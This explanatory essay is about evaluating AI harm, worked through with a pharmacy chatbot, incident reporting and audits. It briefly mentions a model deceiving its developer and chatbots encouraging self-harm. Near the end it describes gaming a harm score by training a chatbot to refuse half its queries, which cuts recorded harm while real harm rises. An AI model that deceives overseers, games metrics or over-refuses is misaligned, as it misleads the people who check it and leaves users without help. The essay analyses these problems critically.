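|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 100,000 | 4% | 80% | 3,200 |
| Assistant B | 100,000 | 6% | 30% | 1,800 |
| Neither | 100,000 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2,500 |

The less accurate assistant, B, prevents 700 harms a year, while the more accurate one, A, adds 700. Accuracy still matters, because if A's makers copied B's display and only 30% of A's users acted on its errors, A would cause 1,200 harms, fewer than B.

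The formula also shows how wrong the estimates can be before the decision changes. B is better than no chatbot as long as fewer than 42% of its users act on errors. If 30 out of 100 volunteers did so, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%, so B narrowly passes. It would fail if its mistakes were on average more than about 1.4 times as serious as the mistakes customers make on their own.

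*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method that uses a similar breakdown into failure, harm after failure, and severity. Nobody has yet validated the method, and Srivastava points out that it misses harm that occurs without any failure. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might correctly answer a question about overdoses from someone who intends to take one. The pharmacy would need to study such cases separately.

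### Harm to a person and harm in total

B's total doesn't show who suffers. If each query comes from a different customer, the same totals could result if B harmed 1,800 people who would otherwise have been fine while protecting 2,500 others, or if all 1,800 would have made the same mistake anyway.

The definition of harm to a person in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also compares what happened to her with what would otherwise have happened. But comparing options person by person can lead in a circle when there are more than two. Suppose three patients would have these results with three treatments, where a higher number is better:

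| Treatment | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that a formal definition of harm can rank three tuberculosis treatments in a circle. In their example, choosing treatment X over Y leaves two of the three patients worse off, as does choosing Y over Z or Z over X, so whichever treatment a doctor picks, another looks less harmful. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, the average value of their results. Ranking by total expected harm also avoids the circle, because each treatment gets a single number, but it allows one person's gain to cancel another's loss.

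### Splitting the total by group

Disaggregated evaluation can reveal some of those losses. Suppose 90,000 of the queries are in English and 10,000 are in other languages, and that B gets 4% of the English ones wrong and 24% of the others. Its overall error rate is still 6%. Suppose also that in both groups, 2.5% of queries would lead to harm without a chatbot, and 30% of users act on B's errors.

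| Queries | Harms with B | Harms without B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 in English | 1,080 | 2,250 | 1,170 fewer |
| 10,000 in other languages | 720 | 250 | 470 more |

B nearly triples the harm to customers who write in other languages. The pharmacy could offer B only in English and send everyone else to a pharmacist, which would prevent 1,170 harms instead of 700.

The main weakness of reporting by group is a shortage of data. In a random test of 1,000 queries, only about 100 would be in other languages, and about 24 of those would get wrong answers. That is too few to estimate what share of these customers act on errors. The share matters because if it were above 59% instead of 30%, B would cause more harm overall than having no chatbot.

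### After release

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) advises developers and health organisations to monitor AI actively after release, because complaints and reports of serious accidents are unlikely to be enough. Automatic monitoring has gaps too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

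A reporting system has to specify what counts as an incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds three other choices: what information a report should contain, who must or may submit one, and who receives it. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing rules define incidents differently. The EU's AI Act covers serious harm that has already happened, and requires reports within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's law covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and includes some events that haven't hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York has adopted the same definition.

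None of these laws would require a report if a pharmacist caught a dangerous answer before the customer took anything. Industries such as aviation study near misses like this to find faults before they injure someone. The pharmacy could ask its staff to record near misses.

The weakness of incident reports is that their number depends on more than how dangerous a system is. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, it also depends on how much people use the system and how readily they report problems:

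$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimate that over the same period such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of bad responses and the number of reports both grew.

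These estimates are rough. The response rates come from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, and the researchers applied them to all such conversations with every company's chatbots, so the numbers are probably too high. When they allowed for uncertainty, the probability that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation was about 59%. The researchers also counted bad responses, and nobody knows how many led to an injury.

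### A threshold and someone to check it

Before it sees any results, the pharmacy should decide what result would make it withdraw the chatbot. Otherwise, managers who have paid for B may find reasons to keep it. Evaluators often skip this step. Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures they examined came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

A simple rule would be to withdraw B from any group it harms more than the baseline. Srivastava adds that an organisation should never treat an unresolved result as safe, so too little data would not count as a pass. The pharmacy also has to allow for chance. If its weekly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. It would need a stricter test, which might take longer to detect a real problem.

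A threshold's weakness is that measurement cannot determine where to set it. American employers, for instance, use a rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. A company can use data to check whether it meets this threshold, but not to determine whether 80% is fair.

People outside an AI company also need to be able to check its work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the system used, and make them available to investigators. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data with researchers, since otherwise the companies control the evidence about their own products.

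In aviation, bodies separate from the airlines and the regulators investigate accidents. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that AI incident databases lack specialist investigators like aviation's.

Outside access has two weaknesses. Customers' questions about medicines amount to medical records, and removing names doesn't always hide who asked. A company can also hire an auditor who does little checking. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini report that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify because there are few shared standards for what an audit involves.

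### Rare and slow harms

Some harms are too rare or too slow for these methods to detect in time. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments with AI to studying diet by watching someone eat a single meal. They suggest following large groups of people for long periods instead. One study could track 13- to 17-year-olds without depression for a year to see whether heavy chatbot users are more likely to become depressed.

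Heavy chatbot users may differ from light users in other ways. For example, teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying sudden changes in exposure that have little to do with users' own moods, such as when a company tightens its safety filters on one date, or one country passes a law and its neighbour doesn't. Even then, the chatbot may change several times before the study ends. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that generational differences also complicate comparisons between age groups, because today's 15-year-olds grew up with different technology from today's 25-year-olds. It also warns that a lack of recorded incidents at some stage of life may mean only that nobody was looking for them.

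When a catastrophe has never happened, evaluators have no affected people to follow, but they can test for dangerous capabilities and ask experts for probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if existing practices continued. Like the 2022 survey of AI researchers, this study measures opinion. No current method can measure this kind of risk the way the pharmacy measures its own risks.

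### Contested values and unlike harms

People also disagree about what harm is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. An evaluator can't settle that, but can score the same conversations under several definitions and publish all the results. If one chatbot does best under every definition, a buyer can choose it without resolving the dispute. If the definitions favour different chatbots, the evaluation can only show that someone has to choose between values.

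Even people who agree on what counts as harm may disagree about how much each kind matters. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes six levels of severity and treats the deaths, dollars and lost jobs at each level as equivalent. An evaluator can then add them up, but the total depends on those equivalences. *AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids them by using only the order of severity levels. That can show which kinds of harm tend to be severe, but not how many moderate injuries are as bad as one severe injury. Srivastava refuses to put prices on non-financial harms or combine everything into one score.

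The best approach is to count each kind of harm separately and work out what weight would change the decision. Suppose B prevents 700 dangerous combinations a year but exposes the private medical questions of 50 customers. B does more harm than good only if one exposure is worse than 14 dangerous combinations. Most people would probably say that it isn't, so the pharmacy doesn't need an exact weight. When reasonable people disagree about whether an exposure is that bad, the calculation can't settle the decision. It also can't determine whether it is fair to expose some customers' secrets to protect others. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) also raises this problem of combining harms to different people.

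### Benefits forgone

An evaluator who looks only for harm may keep a useful system away from people. Comparing the system with a baseline answers much of this objection, because the baseline includes the harm people suffer without the system. Rejecting B because it causes 1,800 harms would leave customers with 2,500 harms.

Organisations may reject a system even when it is a net benefit. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) considers the self-driving taxis that Cruise ran in San Francisco a considerable net benefit compared with human drivers. After a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, a Cruise taxi dragged her, a mistake that a human driver would not have made. That one event outweighed the benefit in the decision whether to keep using the taxis. People notice an injury that a machine causes but cannot identify the people it saved.

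Publishing the baseline beside every harm figure would help, but the comparison would count only one kind of benefit, a reduction in that same harm. A chatbot may also save people a long trip or explain a diagnosis they were too embarrassed to ask about. Evaluators have to measure those benefits separately, and then they face the same problem of weighing unlike things.

### Attribution to one system

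An evaluator can estimate a chatbot's average effect on harm without knowing what caused each case. A customer might consult two chatbots, a website and a cousin before taking a dangerous combination, and nobody may ever know which of them made the difference. But if the evaluator randomly chooses which customers get the chatbot being tested, the other influences should be about equal in both groups, and any large difference in harm is probably due to that chatbot.

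This works less well when one person's use affects others. Parikh and colleagues point out that an algorithm which learns from one user can change what that user's friends see. Researchers can sometimes assign whole schools or towns to different conditions, so that most people who influence one another are in the same group. But if AI lowers trust in the news throughout a country, researchers may have no unaffected group for comparison. Average effects also don't establish whether a chatbot injured a particular person, which is what a court must decide.

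### When a harm score becomes a target

A company that needs a low harm score can get one without making anyone safer. Suppose B's makers train it to refuse half of its 100,000 consequential queries. Its recorded harms fall from 1,800 to 900. But people then take the 50,000 refused queries to pharmacists or websites, or they guess, and 2.5% of those queries lead to harm. That adds 1,250 harms, so the true total rises from 1,800 to 2,150.

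The remedy in this case is to record what happens to everyone who asks, including those who get no answer. Medical researchers similarly count trial patients who stop taking the drug.

A company can also improve its figures by making it harder for people to complain. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal to separate incident reports from legal liability, as aviation does, so that people who admit a mistake don't fear a lawsuit. This should produce more honest reports, but an injured customer may need the same reports to win compensation.

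Evaluators can make cheating harder by changing their tests regularly and checking without warning. These precautions work best for harms that appear quickly, because outsiders can soon compare the score with what happened to users. When harms appear slowly, a company could report better scores for years before anyone knew whether its users were better off.
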